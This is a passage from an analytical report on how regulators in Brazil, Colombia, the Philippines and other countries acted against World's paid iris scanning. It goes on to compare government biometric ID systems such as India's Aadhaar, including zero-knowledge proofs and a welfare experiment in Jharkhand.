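World also wanted to change its legal ground. Brazilian law allows a company to process sensitive data with a person's consent, or without it if the processing is necessary to prevent fraud and protect the person when a system identifies them. If World stopped relying on consent, it would no longer matter whether the payments made that consent invalid, and enrollees could also have lost their right to withdraw. Miola refused the change because World was collecting the same data for the same purpose as before, and the only new circumstance was the ANPD's own order. World had even written that consent was the ground that best protected the people concerned. Miola didn't decide whether fraud prevention could ever justify iris enrolment, so another company could still try to rely on it from the start.

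The other three directors agreed with Miola within about two hours, on the day before World planned to reopen. They set a fine of R$50,000 (then about $8,700) for each day that World disobeyed, up to the legal limit of R$50 million, which would take 1,000 days to reach. The fine was low for an operation of this size. Prosecutors later counted more than 400,000 people scanned in the city of São Paulo. If most of them came in the three months before the appeal failed, World was scanning over 4,000 people a day, and the fine would have added about R$11 per scan. Miola said the board could raise it.

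World made its next proposal on 26 May. Brazilians would receive no tokens for their own scans, but after 24 hours they could send invitation codes to friends and earn tokens for each friend who then visited an Orb. The ANPD's technical staff concluded that this complied with the order because it appeared to remove the direct link between a person's consent and payment.

Director Arthur Sabbat disagreed in July, and Wimmer and the authority's president supported him on 1 August. Sabbat argued that payment would still depend on World capturing somebody's biometrics, so the company had changed only the form of the payment. Taxi apps and banks offer similar referral bonuses, but a taxi app's new customer gets a ride, whereas Sabbat saw the biometric data itself as the object of World's transaction.

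The decision was right, and a simpler argument supports it. People had to be scanned before they could earn referral money by inviting others, so the prospect of payment still affected their own consent. The scheme would also have made every enrollee a recruiter on commission, with the same reason as World's early Orb operators to avoid telling friends why they might refuse.

### Why the Orbs closed anyway

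World could legally have kept scanning Brazilians without paying them. In its January appeal, it told the ANPD that it could end the payments without risk to the operation if it had about 45 days. The ANPD's board refused the extra time, and World stopped operating in Brazil.

The technical work might explain a pause of several weeks, but not a longer one. By 26 May World had changed its software so that people in Brazil couldn't claim tokens for their own scans. It could have reopened on that basis, but instead asked the ANPD to approve the referral rewards too.

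World's March petition gives a better explanation. It argued that the order had made it impossible to rely on consent in a way "compatible with the company's strategy". Miola replied that the company should change its strategy. World probably expected that too few people would enrol without payment. The credential had few uses in Brazil in early 2025, so tokens were the main thing a visitor gained, and each Orb site had rent and staff costs however many people came. The grants also put World's currency into circulation.

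World seems to have preferred closing in Brazil to operating its Orbs without paying people to enrol. Unpaid enrolment would have shown how many Brazilians wanted the credential for its own sake.

### São Paulo's prosecutors ask for more

On 22 July 2026, InfoMoney's *MP pede R$ 240 milhões por coleta de íris atrelada a pagamento* (2026) reported that São Paulo state prosecutors had sued over World's iris scans. The defendants are Tools for Humanity and the Brazilian arm of Amazon's cloud business, according to Gonçalves (2026), *MP processa empresa de escaneamento de irís por práticas abusivas*. The case relies on an inquiry by São Paulo's city council, which found that World had deliberately concentrated its scanning in poor and busy districts.

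The prosecutors say people received between R$300 and R$700, roughly a fifth to nearly half of Brazil's monthly minimum wage. They call this misleading advertising and exploitation of vulnerable consumers. They also allege that World continued to offer benefits through its app after the ANPD's order. They want at least R$240 million in collective damages, about R$600 for each person scanned, as well as compensation for any individual losses.

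The prosecutors are first asking the court to preserve the data and contracts and to suspend scanning for rewards until experts have examined the system. They want the final judgment to permanently ban paid iris scanning and require the irreversible deletion of the data. This sequence is sensible and avoids the conflict in Kenya, where one judge ordered the data kept and another ordered it deleted. The ban would again cover only paid scanning, so World could still scan unpaid volunteers even if the court granted all the prosecutors' requests.

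Tools for Humanity denied irregularities and said it keeps no biometric databases of Brazilian citizens. According to Gonçalves, the company explained that the system splits the data into fragments and sends them to academic institutions abroad, which don't keep them after verifying the person. It is hard to believe that the fragments aren't kept, because without them the system couldn't detect someone enrolling a second time. Either the explanation was garbled or it described only some of the data.

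Amazon's Brazilian company said it hadn't identified any accounts belonging to the entities in the council's inquiry, and that any access to the data would be a matter for whichever international Amazon company had signed the contract. The prosecutors have therefore asked the court to establish which company signed it.

The ANPD's ban on payment was still the main restriction on World in Brazil in late 2026. The authority had not published a final ruling on whether the original consents were valid, so the 400,000 people in São Paulo had no decision about the data World had taken from them.

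### Colombia rules that a fragment is still personal data

World began scanning in Colombia in the first half of 2024. On 21 August, the country's consumer and data protection regulator, the Superintendencia de Industria y Comercio (SIC), announced charges in a post reproduced by the cryptocurrency news site ForkLog. According to FindBiometrics' *Colombian watchdog accuses Worldcoin of data privacy violations*, the main questions were whether World had obtained informed consent, given people clear information and respected their right to have data removed.

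World kept growing during the investigation, which took more than a year. Biometric Update's *Colombia orders World shut-down, citing biometrics compliance failures* reports that World opened its largest shop in the capital, Bogotá, less than two months before the SIC's decision, and that nearly two million Colombians had registered at an Orb. That would be about one in nine of the people World had verified worldwide, so the figure may include people who only had the app.

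In Resolution 78798 of 3 October 2025, the SIC ordered the operation to close immediately and permanently and to delete its sensitive data, including iris codes. It found five violations of Colombia's data protection law. Moss (2026), in *Colombia Confirms the Permanent Shutdown of Worldcoin’s Iris-Scanning Operation*, lists failures to adopt a compliant data policy, set up a procedure for people's requests about their data, protect sensitive data adequately and obtain valid authorisation. The SIC also found that World hadn't explained its purposes clearly and had made people's willingness to hand over sensitive data depend on a financial incentive.

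World replied that the SIC had assessed outdated policies and technology. It said that it did not store biometric data, that users confirmed their consent several times, and that the token was optional and completely separate from verification. The objection about timing is partly fair, because World changed its matching system in 2024. But the SIC ordered the deletion of everything collected since the start, and a later improvement can't make up for consent that people didn't give at the time.

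World argued on appeal that the iris code, once encrypted and split between several computers, was no longer personal data. If that were right, the data protection law wouldn't apply to the fragments, and World wouldn't have to delete them.

The SIC rejected this in Resolution 45710 of 18 June 2026. According to Radio Santa Fe's *SuperIndustria confirma cierre definitivo en Colombia de World Foundation* (2026), the SIC reasoned that World applies its cryptography after collecting the iris, so the collection needs valid consent in any case. It also reasoned that the system's purpose is to single out each person. A fragment alone may not be enough to rebuild the iris, but the system can still recognise someone who has already registered, so the link to that person survives. The SIC accepted encryption and splitting as good security measures but held that they did not release World from its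 other duties.

This is the most important legal finding about World outside Kenya, because it concerns the current design rather than the practices of early recruiters. It is also convincing, because World can't tell customers that it will catch anyone who tries to enrol twice and tell regulators that it holds nothing relating to that person without contradicting itself. The SIC added that World had never clearly explained how it could delete someone's biometrics while continually checking that every enrollee was unique.

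World also challenged the SIC's power over foreign companies and the way it had served its documents. The SIC answered that Colombian law applies to anyone who processes data in the country, even if they have no branch or representative there. The Hague convention on serving papers abroad covers civil and commercial cases, so it didn't apply to a regulator's penalty proceedings. In any event, World had seen the file, asked for evidence and filed its appeals. Kenya's High Court had answered a similar objection by pointing to World's local agents and lawyers. The Colombian rule would work better than the Kenyan court's reasoning against a company that enrolled people entirely through their phones.

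Reports differ on how much World has to stop. Moss writes that World can no longer process any personal data in Colombia. Radio Santa Fe says the closure covers operations that involve sensitive data, which would stop the Orbs but might still allow an app that collected only an email address. The narrower version is probably correct, since it follows the wording of the penalty in Colombia's data protection law.

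An outside body has to certify the deletion and supply technical evidence. This is a stronger requirement than Kenya's supervision, at least on paper, because an independent expert could check all the computers that hold fragments. No certificate appears to have been published by late 2026. Marcasur's *Colombia Confirms Definitive Closure of World Foundation* notes that World has no further appeals within the administrative process, but that doesn't rule out a court challenge.

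### The Philippines: the privacy commission against the technology department

World launched in the Philippines in February 2025. Digital Policy Alert's *National Privacy Commission issued cease and desist order against Tools for Humanity* dates the start of the investigation to 6 February, so the commission began investigating almost immediately. Its cease and desist order is dated 23 September 2025 and became public in early October.

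By then World had 31 Orb sites in the Philippines, according to a deputy commissioner cited by Ronda in the Philippine Star. He put the offer at between 2,000 pesos and about 5,600 pesos' worth of cryptocurrency, or roughly three to eight days' pay at Manila's minimum wage. Context.ph's *Altman-backed program appeals NPC ban on identity project* reports that World said it had enrolled millions of Filipinos. Two million people in eight months would mean about 270 a day at each site, which is possible with several Orbs in a busy mall, though World may also have been counting app users.

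BusinessWorld's *Tools for Humanity asked to stop operations* lists the commission's four grounds for the order as undue influence on consent, a lack of information, excessive collection and a risk of grave and irreparable injury. According to BitPinas' *Why the NPC Ordered World to Stop Iris Scans in PH*, the 66-page order quotes sworn statements from users, one of whom said they registered only because they were promised money. The commission concluded that the tokens created "undue financial pressure". Damazo-Santos (2025), in *Philippines orders Tools for Humanity to halt World App operations, data sharing*, reports that the commission also thought World had exploited people's poverty.

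The affidavits come from people who stood in front of an Orb, so they are better evidence of the effect of tokens than Kenya's High Court had when it discussed the issue. They can't show how common it was to come for the money. People who come for money can also understand what they are agreeing to, so the commission's findings about information matter at least as much.

World showed people a technical 29-page privacy notice immediately before the scan. Ryuji Wolf, its country manager, said in a television interview that every user had a briefing of 10 to 15 minutes and confirmed consent more than once, the last time on a very simple screen. BitPinas' *DICT, Tools for Humanity React to NPC Order* also reports that he compared the tokens to promotions by banks and digital platforms. If people had spent the whole briefing reading the notice, they would have had 20 to 30 seconds a page. A good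 oral summary could make up for that if the person giving it explained the risks as carefully as the benefits.

The commission called the iris scans excessive and disproportionate for proof of personhood. It argued in part that staff could see that a visitor was human because she came in person. The commission misunderstood the service, because staff can't see whether she has already enrolled under another name.

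The commission's better argument, in the same part of the order, was that World hadn't shown why less intrusive methods wouldn't be enough. Many websites only want to keep out bots, so they don't need a scan designed to catch people enrolling twice. A poll or a cash grant has a stronger case for checking uniqueness, but World would still have to show that iris scans did this sufficiently better than, say, government documents to justify the extra risk.

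World told the commission that the Orb erased its images within seconds. The commission found that World had supplied no technical proof of this, and cited a security audit that World itself had submitted. It also found a consent form allowing World to keep image data for up to ten years, which contradicted the company's public statements. The clause may have applied only to people who chose to let World store their images, which its earlier system allowed. Even so, a visitor who read the form and heard the staff would have received conflicting information.

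According to Hogan Lovells' *Philippines orders halt to biometric data collection by global identity platform*, the commission acted before any leak had occurred because it reasoned that a single breach could leave people open to identity fraud for life with no effective remedy. This is a strong reason to stop further collection quickly, and it also applies to existing records. BitPinas lists commands to stop scanning, remove World's app from Philippine app stores and stop transferring the data already collected, but none to delete that data.

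World called the order a surprising reversal, blamed a change in the commission's leadership, and warned that more than 1,000 Filipinos worked for the project. According to InsiderPH's *World App operator*, World's lawyer called the decision a dangerous precedent for technology companies, and the company had spent a year on compliance and had registered with the commission. As in Kenya, registration is weak evidence of compliance.

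World had a better reason to be surprised by the order, because another part of the government had encouraged the company. In 2024 the Department of Information and Communications Technology admitted World to its sandbox, a programme for testing new technology, and after several months of tests gave it a letter of support. BitPinas' *NPC Commissioner Shares Cease-and-Desist Order vs. Tools for Humanity Over World App* notes that the order came as the department's secretary, Henry Aguda, was announcing a partnership with Tools for Humanity.

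Aguda said he respected the commission's decision but still wanted the project to continue. He thought World could complement the national ID and make the distribution of public funds more transparent. He said the system turned an eye into a long number and split that number into parts stored in America, Australia and another country, so that nobody could identify a person from one part. He was right about a single part, but in World's published design any two of the three parts are enough to rebuild the code.

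The department had tested whether the technology worked, while the commission examined whether people had validly consented to it and whether World needed so much data. The commission is attached to the department to coordinate policy, but it makes its decisions independently, and did so in this case.

World said it would ask the commission to reconsider. No ruling on the request seems to be public. Aguda said in October 2025 that talks were under way, but World's June 2026 list of priority countries does not include the Philippines.

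### Thailand orders deletion, Indonesia suspends a registration

In October 2025 Thailand's securities regulator and cybercrime police raided an iris-scanning site that they linked to an unlicensed exchange of World's tokens for cash. In November the Personal Data Protection Committee ordered the local operator to stop exchanging tokens for iris scans and to delete the data of 1.2 million people. The committee considered that offering tokens for scans broke Thai data protection law.

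Thailand's order, like Colombia's, covers old data as well as new scans. It is harder to tell whether anyone has checked that the old data was deleted. World halted scanning in Thailand, and the country isn't among its current priorities.

Indonesia suspended World in May 2025 on much narrower grounds. After public reports of suspicious activity, the Ministry of Communication and Digital Affairs froze the registration that online services need there. The ministry said one of World's local companies wasn't registered and the service had been using another's registration. World paused scanning and said it would clarify the requirements.

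The ministry could act within days of the reports because it is quick to prove that a company is unregistered. But World can correct its registration without changing how it recruits or pays people. The freeze did nothing for the West Java villagers whom World scanned in the trials, since it left open whether they had consented and what should happen to their data.

### Acting through consumer law, or hardly at all

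The Dominican Republic acted against World through contract law. Diario Digital's *Tribunal rechaza intento de la empresa para reanudar operaciones suspendidas* (2025) reports that the consumer agency, Pro Consumidor, suspended World on 14 November 2024 over abusive clauses in its standard contracts. The agency also objected that World was scanning irises without clear guarantees about security or use. A month later, it suspended World's terms and conditions and privacy statement.

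Suspending the documents was clever, because World relies on people's acceptance of them to show consent. World asked an administrative court to let it resume, and lost. Diario Digital's *Tribunal reitera la validez de las medidas impuestas por Pro consumidor* (2025) describes a second ruling, reported in April 2025, in which the court held that the agency's measures did not infringe the freedom to do business. A country without a strong data protection authority could use the same method, since most countries have some law against unfair terms in contracts that customers can't negotiate.

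El Cronista's *Más de 700,000 personas en peligro en México* reports that World had scanned more than 700,000 people in Mexico, attracting them with payments that fell from an initial 1,000 pesos to 50 a month. Mexico abolished its independent data protection institute in 2025, and a government ministry inherited its powers, so El Cronista's conclusion that no authority can now protect these people is too strong. But a ministry has less freedom to act against a project that other parts of the government may favour, as the Philippine case suggests.

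### What governments offered World

Malaysia's government has been the most receptive to World in the region. In August 2024 MIMOS, a state research agency, and MyEG, a company that runs online government services, signed a memorandum of understanding with the Worldcoin Foundation and Tools for Humanity to explore uses for World ID in the country's digital services. As a statement of intent, the memorandum neither obliged Malaysia to adopt World ID nor exempted World from Malaysian law.

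The Philippine sandbox also gave World less than it may have believed. The department ran tests and wrote a letter, but it had no power to decide whether World's consent procedure was lawful. Both arrangements were still useful to World in recruiting the public, because a link with the government can reassure people who would never read a privacy notice. Residents of Gunungguruh had enrolled partly because they thought the government was behind the event.

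Before lending its name to a test of such a system, a government could reasonably require that the privacy regulator approve it, that the volunteers receive no tokens, and that the results be published. The Philippine department tested the system before the commission had reached a view on the consent procedure, so the two were openly disagreeing by the time large numbers of people had enrolled.

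### Richer jurisdictions found many of the same faults

Spain's data protection agency ordered World to stop collecting data in March 2024, after complaints that it scanned minors, gave people inadequate information and didn't let them withdraw consent. Later that month, Portugal suspended collection for 90 days over similar concerns. Neither order relied mainly on how payment affects poor people.

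Both orders were temporary because, under European law, one national authority normally leads an investigation for the whole European Union, and the others can take urgent measures for up to three months. World's European office is in Bavaria, so the Bavarian authority led. World lost a court challenge to the Spanish order, then agreed in June 2024 to stay out of Spain until the end of the year or until the Bavarian authority reached a decision.

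In December 2024, Bavaria's data protection authority ordered World to provide a deletion procedure that complied with European law, obtain explicit consent for some uses, and erase certain data it had collected without a sufficient legal basis. World appealed, arguing that its newer system made the data anonymous. Colombia's regulator rejected much the same argument eighteen months later, and its reasoning would also make sense under European law.

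In May 2024, Hong Kong's privacy commissioner ordered World to stop all scanning. The commissioner found it unnecessary to collect face and iris images, partly because staff at the sites could see that a visitor was human, and considered it excessive to keep images for up to ten years to train AI. The Philippine commission later raised both objections, including the mistaken point about staff.

In September 2024, South Korea's data protection authority fined the Worldcoin Foundation and Tools for Humanity about 1.1 billion won (roughly $800,000). World had not properly told people why it was collecting their iris data or that it was sending the data abroad. The authority also ordered corrections, but let World continue operating if it made them. South Korea and Germany are now among the five countries on which World plans to concentrate.

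The richer jurisdictions shared many concerns with Brazil, Colombia and the Philippines, especially about the information given to users and the deletion of their data. They put less emphasis on payment, probably because a grant of the same size matters less to people on higher wages. Their remedies were not consistently stronger or weaker than those of the other three countries. Hong Kong and the Philippines both stopped all operations, while Colombia went further than Spain or Portugal by making its closure permanent.

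| Place | Authority's action | Main grounds | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | January 2025: no payment for scans, but scanning legal | Consent neither free nor informed | Board kept the ban in August 2025; prosecutors sued in July 2026 |
| Colombia | October 2025: permanent closure and deletion | Invalid consent, unclear purposes, weak policies | SIC confirmed the order in June 2026; deletion needs outside certification |
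| Philippines | September 2025: halt to scanning, the app and data transfers | Undue influence, poor information, excessive collection | World sought reconsideration; no public ruling |
| Thailand | November 2025: halt and deletion for 1.2 million people | Tokens in exchange for biometrics | Scanning halted; no public proof of deletion |
| Indonesia | May 2025: frozen registration | Registration failures | World paused scanning; no known return |
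| Dominican Republic | November 2024: suspension, then of the contract documents | Abusive contract terms | Court upheld the measures in 2025 |
| Spain | March 2024: temporary halt | Minors, information, withdrawal of consent | World agreed in June 2024 to extend its pause |
| Portugal | March 2024: 90-day halt | Minors, information, deletion | Temporary order expired |
| Bavaria | December 2024: deletion procedure and partial deletion | No sufficient legal basis for some data | World appealed; Germany is a priority market |
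| Hong Kong | May 2024: halt to all scanning | Unnecessary collection, long retention | No known return |
| South Korea | September 2024: fine and corrections | Poor information, transfers abroad | World still operates; priority market |

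## Government biometric ID programmes as a rival source of proof

The Philippine privacy commission ordered World to stop scanning irises in September 2025. Less than a year later, the country's central bank proposed connecting every bank to the national ID system, which records irises as well as faces and fingerprints. Any government that has already checked each resident's biometrics against everyone else's could offer proof of personhood without sending anyone to an Orb.

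### How Aadhaar enrols people and recognises them

India has issued Aadhaar numbers since 2010. At an enrolment centre, an operator records each applicant's name, date of birth, gender and address, photographs their face, and scans ten fingerprints and both irises. The Unique Identification Authority of India (UIDAI), which runs the programme, compares the applicant with everyone already enrolled and issues a random 12-digit number if it finds no match. Foreigners living in India can enrol, so the number isn't evidence of citizenship. Children under five enrol without fingerprints or iris scans, and UIDAI can't check them for duplicates until they add these.

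About 1.34 billion people held live Aadhaar numbers in March 2026, according to the Ministry of Electronics and IT's *UIDAI enabling multi-modal authentication, facilitating periodic updation of details and strengthening infrastructure* (2026). That is about 74 times the number of people World has verified.

To authenticate someone, a bank or ration shop sends UIDAI her Aadhaar number and a fingerprint, an iris scan, a photo of her face or a one-time code from her phone. UIDAI compares this only with the record for that number. According to the Ministry of Electronics and IT's *Aadhaar is the world's largest biometric identity system* (2026), only approved organisations may request authentication, and they must use certified devices and may not keep the biometrics. They must keep a log of each authentication for two years and then archive it for another five.

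UIDAI doesn't record why an organisation wants to authenticate someone. This only partly protects people's privacy, because UIDAI knows which organisation asked and can easily guess the purpose if it was, for example, a gas company. UIDAI also can't tell from its own records whether the purpose was permitted, so it has to rely on audits.

UIDAI's chairman, Neelkanth Mishra, put Aadhaar's volume at about 100 million authentications a day in September 2026. The IANS report *UIDAI prepares Aadhaar infrastructure for 300 million daily authentications* (2026) adds that the agency is preparing for 250 to 300 million. At 100 million a day, Aadhaar takes less than five days to match the 475 million proofs World has recorded in its entire history.

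Face authentication is growing especially fast. UIDAI handled 193.6 million face checks in July 2025, up from 57.7 million a year earlier, according to the Ministry of Electronics and IT's *Aadhaar Face Authentication hits all time high of 19.36 Cr transactions* (2025). Pensioners in India must periodically prove they are alive, and almost 60% of those who did so digitally in November 2025 used face authentication, as the Ministry's *UIDAI records 231 crore Aadhaar authentication transactions in November* (2025) reports. In September 2026, UIDAI released software that lets banks and other organisations build the face check into their own apps, according to IANS's *UIDAI launches Aadhaar Face Authentication SDK and Sandbox* (2026).

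A face check can help a retired labourer whose fingerprints have worn away. Daily Excelsior's *Aadhaar face authentication jumps over threefold to 19.36 cr in Jul* (2025) reports that the Internet Freedom Foundation, an Indian civil rights group, fears the method could also deprive people. Both could easily be true, since the labourer benefits from having an extra method but loses out if face checks become the only one.

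### Almost one number per person

Because false matches multiply with the size of a register, UIDAI has to find several matching biometrics before it treats someone as a duplicate. Ford points out that a cheat with a bribed operator or a tampered machine could exploit this by enrolling a false identity with one of his own thumbprints and invented data for the other fingers and the eyes. One matching thumbprint wouldn't flag him as a duplicate, but it would be enough to authenticate him later. If an investigator noticed the match, the cheat could reply that an error rate of 1 in 10,000 would produce 100,000 innocent matches to his thumb.

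India's government auditor reported in 2022 that UIDAI had cancelled about 475,000 duplicate Aadhaar numbers by November 2019. That was about one in 2,600 of the numbers issued, which is a good result for a programme of this size. But the figure covers only the duplicates UIDAI found, and would leave out those obtained by people careful enough to avoid detection.

Numbers that remain active after their holders die are a bigger problem for anyone trying to count living people. In November 2025, UIDAI announced that it had deactivated more than 20 million Aadhaar numbers belonging to dead people, about 1.5% of the register. Until then, a relative who kept a dead person's phone could have received one-time codes meant for that person. A biometric check would stop most of this, so a website that wanted one living person per account would need to require that check.

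### Turning a state document into an anonymous proof

UIDAI already gives many organisations a pseudonym for each person instead of her Aadhaar number. The pseudonym is the same each time she authenticates with that organisation but different for every other organisation. It works much like World's nullifier and would let a website count her only once. But UIDAI calculates the pseudonym and handles every authentication request, so it can see which organisations she deals with.

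A zero-knowledge proof can take UIDAI out of the exchange. The QR code on an Aadhaar letter contains the holder's name, date of birth, address and photograph, along with UIDAI's digital signature. The chip in a modern passport holds similar data signed by the country that issued it. If a website wants one vote per person, the proof works in four steps:

1. The visitor's phone reads the signed data from the QR code or chip.
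2. It computes a nullifier from part of the data and a label for the poll: nullifier = hash(*document data*, label).
3. It produces a proof that the state's signature on the data is valid and that the nullifier came from the same data.
4. The website checks the proof against the state's public key and rejects any nullifier it has already seen.

She can vote without giving the website her name or letting the state know that she voted. Developers have built working versions, including Anon Aadhaar, which came from a research group backed by the Ethereum Foundation and computes the nullifier from the photograph in the QR code.

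The weak point is the document data. World's nullifier depends on a secret that should be stored only on the holder's phone, whereas the state has its own copy of everything on an ID card. A government that obtained the website's list of nullifiers could compute every resident's nullifier and look for matches. At a million calculations a second, it could check 1.34 billion people in about 22 minutes.

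The designers could mix a secret number into the calculation, but then a cheat could pick a new secret and vote again. To prevent that, some organisation would have to register each person's first secret and refuse any later one. It would be acting as an issuer, and people would have to trust it much as they now trust World.

Signed data is also easy to copy. A hotel that keeps a copy of a guest's Aadhaar letter has her QR code, so a dishonest clerk could create a proof in her name and use up her vote. Anon Aadhaar lets a website require a recently signed code, which is harder for the clerk to get because downloading one requires access to the guest's phone. Many passport chips contain a key that can't be copied, so a proof could require the chip itself.

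A change to an identity document can also make a website treat its holder as a new person. If she updates her Aadhaar photograph, for example, Anon Aadhaar gives her a new nullifier. Renewing a passport has the same effect if the nullifier depends on the passport number. Deriving the nullifier from only her name and date of birth would avoid this, but the website could not then tell her apart from anyone who shared both.

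UIDAI's own app has moved towards revealing less about its users. It can show that someone is over 18 without sharing a copy of her card, as Mishra explained in Kanchwala's *Instead Of Humans Trying To Authenticate, They May Delegate It To Agents* (2026). This protects her privacy but doesn't stop her from voting twice, because hundreds of millions of people can prove the same thing.

### People with no papers, two passports or no body

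Proof based on passports identifies distinct passports rather than distinct people. A woman with Kenyan and British passports could vote twice on a website without breaking any rule. The website could accept documents from only one country, but that would exclude everyone else. Requiring a passport also excludes people who don't have one, including more than nine in ten Indians.

The proof also depends on the honesty of every state whose signature a website accepts. Ford notes that a fraudster often needs to trick, bribe or threaten only one official to obtain a false identity, and that spy agencies routinely use false identities. A government could also sign records for a million people who don't exist. Each record would produce a valid proof, and because the proofs reveal no names, outsiders would struggle to investigate. A website could cap the accounts from each country at its population,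 but this would expose the fraud only if the country's real and fake accounts together exceeded the cap.

Ford judged in 2020 that government ID clearly fails on privacy and inclusion, and that its security and equality are questionable. Zero-knowledge proofs have since weakened his privacy objection, but his inclusion objection still holds because cryptography cannot help people if no state will issue them a document.

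Stateless people, whom no country recognises as citizens, are the clearest example. *Asia-Pacific digital identity rollout reveals widening regional divide* (Liang, 2026) covers a regional report which found that countries were introducing digital ID at very different speeds and warned that the new systems could further exclude stateless people. A shop that used to accept a letter from a village head might stop doing so once nearly everyone else could scan a code.

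Being on a register can also hurt stateless people. Human Rights Watch reported in 2021 that Bangladesh had given data on at least 830,000 Rohingya refugees, including biometrics, to Myanmar, the country they had fled. The data came from a registration that Bangladesh ran jointly with the UN refugee agency. Refugees said they had understood the registration as a way to get aid, while the agency said it had asked for their consent.

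In northern Kenya, deduplication has kept some citizens from getting national ID cards. During droughts, some Kenyan Somalis registered as refugees to get food. When they later applied for ID cards, officials correctly matched their fingerprints to the refugee database, but wrongly concluded that they were not citizens and turned them away. This has affected an estimated 40,000 or more people.

### Paid to enrol, or charged for refusing

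Where World paid people to enrol, governments more often attach an ID to something people already have or need.

Since 1 October 2026, Indian households have had to complete a biometric Aadhaar check to buy cooking gas at the subsidised price, according to IANS's *Aadhaar authentication mandatory for subsidised LPG refills from Oct 1* (2026). Those who decline can still buy it at the market price after registering their choice. The government says the check removes duplicate connections and stops businesses from using household cylinders.

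Free Press Journal's *LPG Subsidy Rule Changes From October 1* reports that nearly 90% of household customers had already authenticated. India has roughly 330 million household gas connections, so the remaining tenth would be more than 30 million. The gas companies had extended an earlier deadline in August by a week because queues were so long, according to The Hitavada's *Final call for LPG e-KYC; Deadline ends today* (2026).

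Households on the government's scheme for poorer families get the subsidy on four LPG refills a year, down from nine (Business Today, *LPG users, here's why you shouldn't miss the August 16 e-KYC deadline*, 2026). The subsidy they could lose is smaller than before, but they are the households least able to afford the loss.

| Scheme | What depends on enrolment | What someone who refuses can do |
|---|---|---|
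| World in Kenya, 2023 | A token grant worth about 7,000 shillings | Walk away no worse off |
| Cooking gas in India, 2026 | The subsidised price | Pay the market price |
| Food rations in India | Subsidised grain | Ask for another way to prove identity, as the law allows |
| SIM cards in Nigeria, 2022 | Outgoing calls | Very little; the government barred calls from about 73 million unlinked lines |
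| Bank accounts in the Philippines, 2026 draft | Identification through the state register | Show other documents |

The Nigerian rule is much worse than World's grant by the test for coercion that medical ethicists apply to payments, because the rule left people worse off and gave them no good alternative. The gas rule is milder, though a poor family may not see paying the market price as a real option.

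Some aid programmes scan refugees' irises before letting them collect food. In *A Risk Assessment Framework for Digital Identification Systems*, Woodruff, Drewry and colleagues (2025) use this as an example of biometrics where something simpler, such as a code, might work well enough at less risk. Supporters reply that iris scans stop people from registering twice. Both have a point, because registration and food collection are separate tasks. An agency could scan irises once, at registration, to prevent duplicates, and then accept a card or code each time someone collects food.

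### What the government says India has gained

India's government presents Aadhaar as a way to get benefits to the right people. More than 3,100 benefit schemes and 360 public services use it, according to the Ministry of Electronics and IT, which credits it with removing duplicate and ineligible recipients. Linking it to bank accounts also lets the state pay people directly, so fewer officials can take a share.

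A 2025 assessment by the BlueKraft Digital Foundation, which the government publicised, put the total savings from direct benefit payments at 3.48 trillion rupees, or about $40 billion. More than half came from food subsidies. Such figures don't distinguish between stopping fraud and cutting off people in need, because cancelling a ration card saves the same amount in either case.

The claim about inclusion has better evidence. The consultancy Dalberg surveyed more than 167,000 people for its 2019 *State of Aadhaar* report, with funding from Omidyar Network India. Almost half had used Aadhaar to get at least one service for the first time. But 0.8% had lost a major welfare benefit for reasons connected with Aadhaar, which would be several million people across India. About 30% of homeless people had no Aadhaar number.

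### The Jharkhand experiment

For *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs* (2020), Karthik Muralidharan, Paul Niehaus and Sandip Sukhtankar ran a large experiment on biometric checks for food rations in Jharkhand, one of India's poorest states. Ration shops there sell subsidised grain, and dealers have long kept some back to sell at market prices.

The state was about to give ration dealers machines that check a customer's fingerprint against Aadhaar. The economists randomly chose 87 of 132 subdistricts to get the machines first, leaving 45 for comparison. About 15 million people received rations in the area. The economists surveyed households about what they had received, and measured leakage as the difference between that amount and the grain the state had sent out according to official records.

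The checks didn't reduce leakage, and they made collecting rations slightly more expensive for the average household. The 23% of households that hadn't linked an Aadhaar number to their ration card when the study began were hurt most. The value of their rations fell by about 10%, and their chance of getting nothing rose by about 10 percentage points. Averaged across all households, that rise is only about 2 points (0.23 × 10), so reporting only the average would have hidden most of the harm.

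The machines failed to reduce leakage because a fingerprint shows that the customer came to the shop, but not how much grain the dealer gave her. He could take her print for five kilograms and hand over four. A better identity check could catch fake customers, but they seem to have been a minor problem in Jharkhand.

In July 2017, the state began using the machines' records to work out how much grain each dealer should have left, and cut the dealer's next delivery by that amount. Leakage then fell a lot, but households also received less grain. Their losses made up about 22% of the government's savings in the subdistricts that got machines first and 34% in the others. Many dealers had already sold the missing stock, and they evidently passed part of the shortage on to their customers. The state suspended the policy after a few months of complaints. Because the policy started everywhere at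 once, these results come from comparisons over time and are less certain than the experimental ones.

The same economists had found much better results in Andhra Pradesh, where biometric smartcards were used to pay pensions and wages from a public works scheme. In that experiment, published in 2016 and covering about 19 million people, leakage from the works scheme fell by around 41%, with no sign that people lost access. Officials could still pay someone who had no card. Together, the two studies strongly support biometric payments that have a working alternative, but offer little support for requiring people to pass a biometric check to receive food.

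Indian law requires an alternative to Aadhaar authentication. The Ministry of Electronics and IT says that under the Aadhaar Act, no eligible person may lose a benefit because they have no Aadhaar number or can't authenticate. The ministry accepts that checks can fail because of poor connections, faulty devices or mismatched data. But people collecting grain depend on the ration dealer to offer them another method, and if they leave without their grain, the dealer may be able to sell it.

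Santoshi Kumari, an 11-year-old girl in Jharkhand, died in September 2017 after her family had dropped off the ration list and gone months without rations. Activists said officials had cancelled the family's ration card because it wasn't linked to Aadhaar. The government disputed that she had starved and blamed malaria.

### Limits that people won in court

In September 2018, four of five judges on India's Supreme Court upheld most of the Aadhaar Act. According to Moneylife's *Aadhaar eKYC for LPG*, the ruling left in place Section 7, which lets the government require Aadhaar for subsidies and benefits. The court also allowed the link with income tax, but it struck down the rules that made people link their bank accounts and SIM cards to Aadhaar, and the part of the Act that let private companies demand authentication under a contract. The dissenting judge, D.Y. Chandrachud, would have struck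 down the whole Act.

The judgment allows a requirement to authenticate for cooking gas (LPG) only when people claim the subsidy, so Moneylife criticised an official post which said that "all domestic LPG consumers" had to authenticate. The October rule fits the judgment better because people can refuse to authenticate and pay full price.

Parliament and the government have since allowed much of the private use of Aadhaar again. A 2019 amendment let banks and telephone companies use it if the customer agrees and can choose another form of ID. Rules issued in January 2025 let other private organisations apply to use it for purposes such as making services easier to reach. Mishra counts more than 600 organisations now using Aadhaar. The ruling still matters because companies have to offer a choice, but that is much weaker protection than barring them from using Aadhaar.

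The court also barred UIDAI from keeping authentication records for more than six months. The organisations that request authentications still keep theirs for years, so anyone who collected the logs from all of them could reconstruct much of a person's life.

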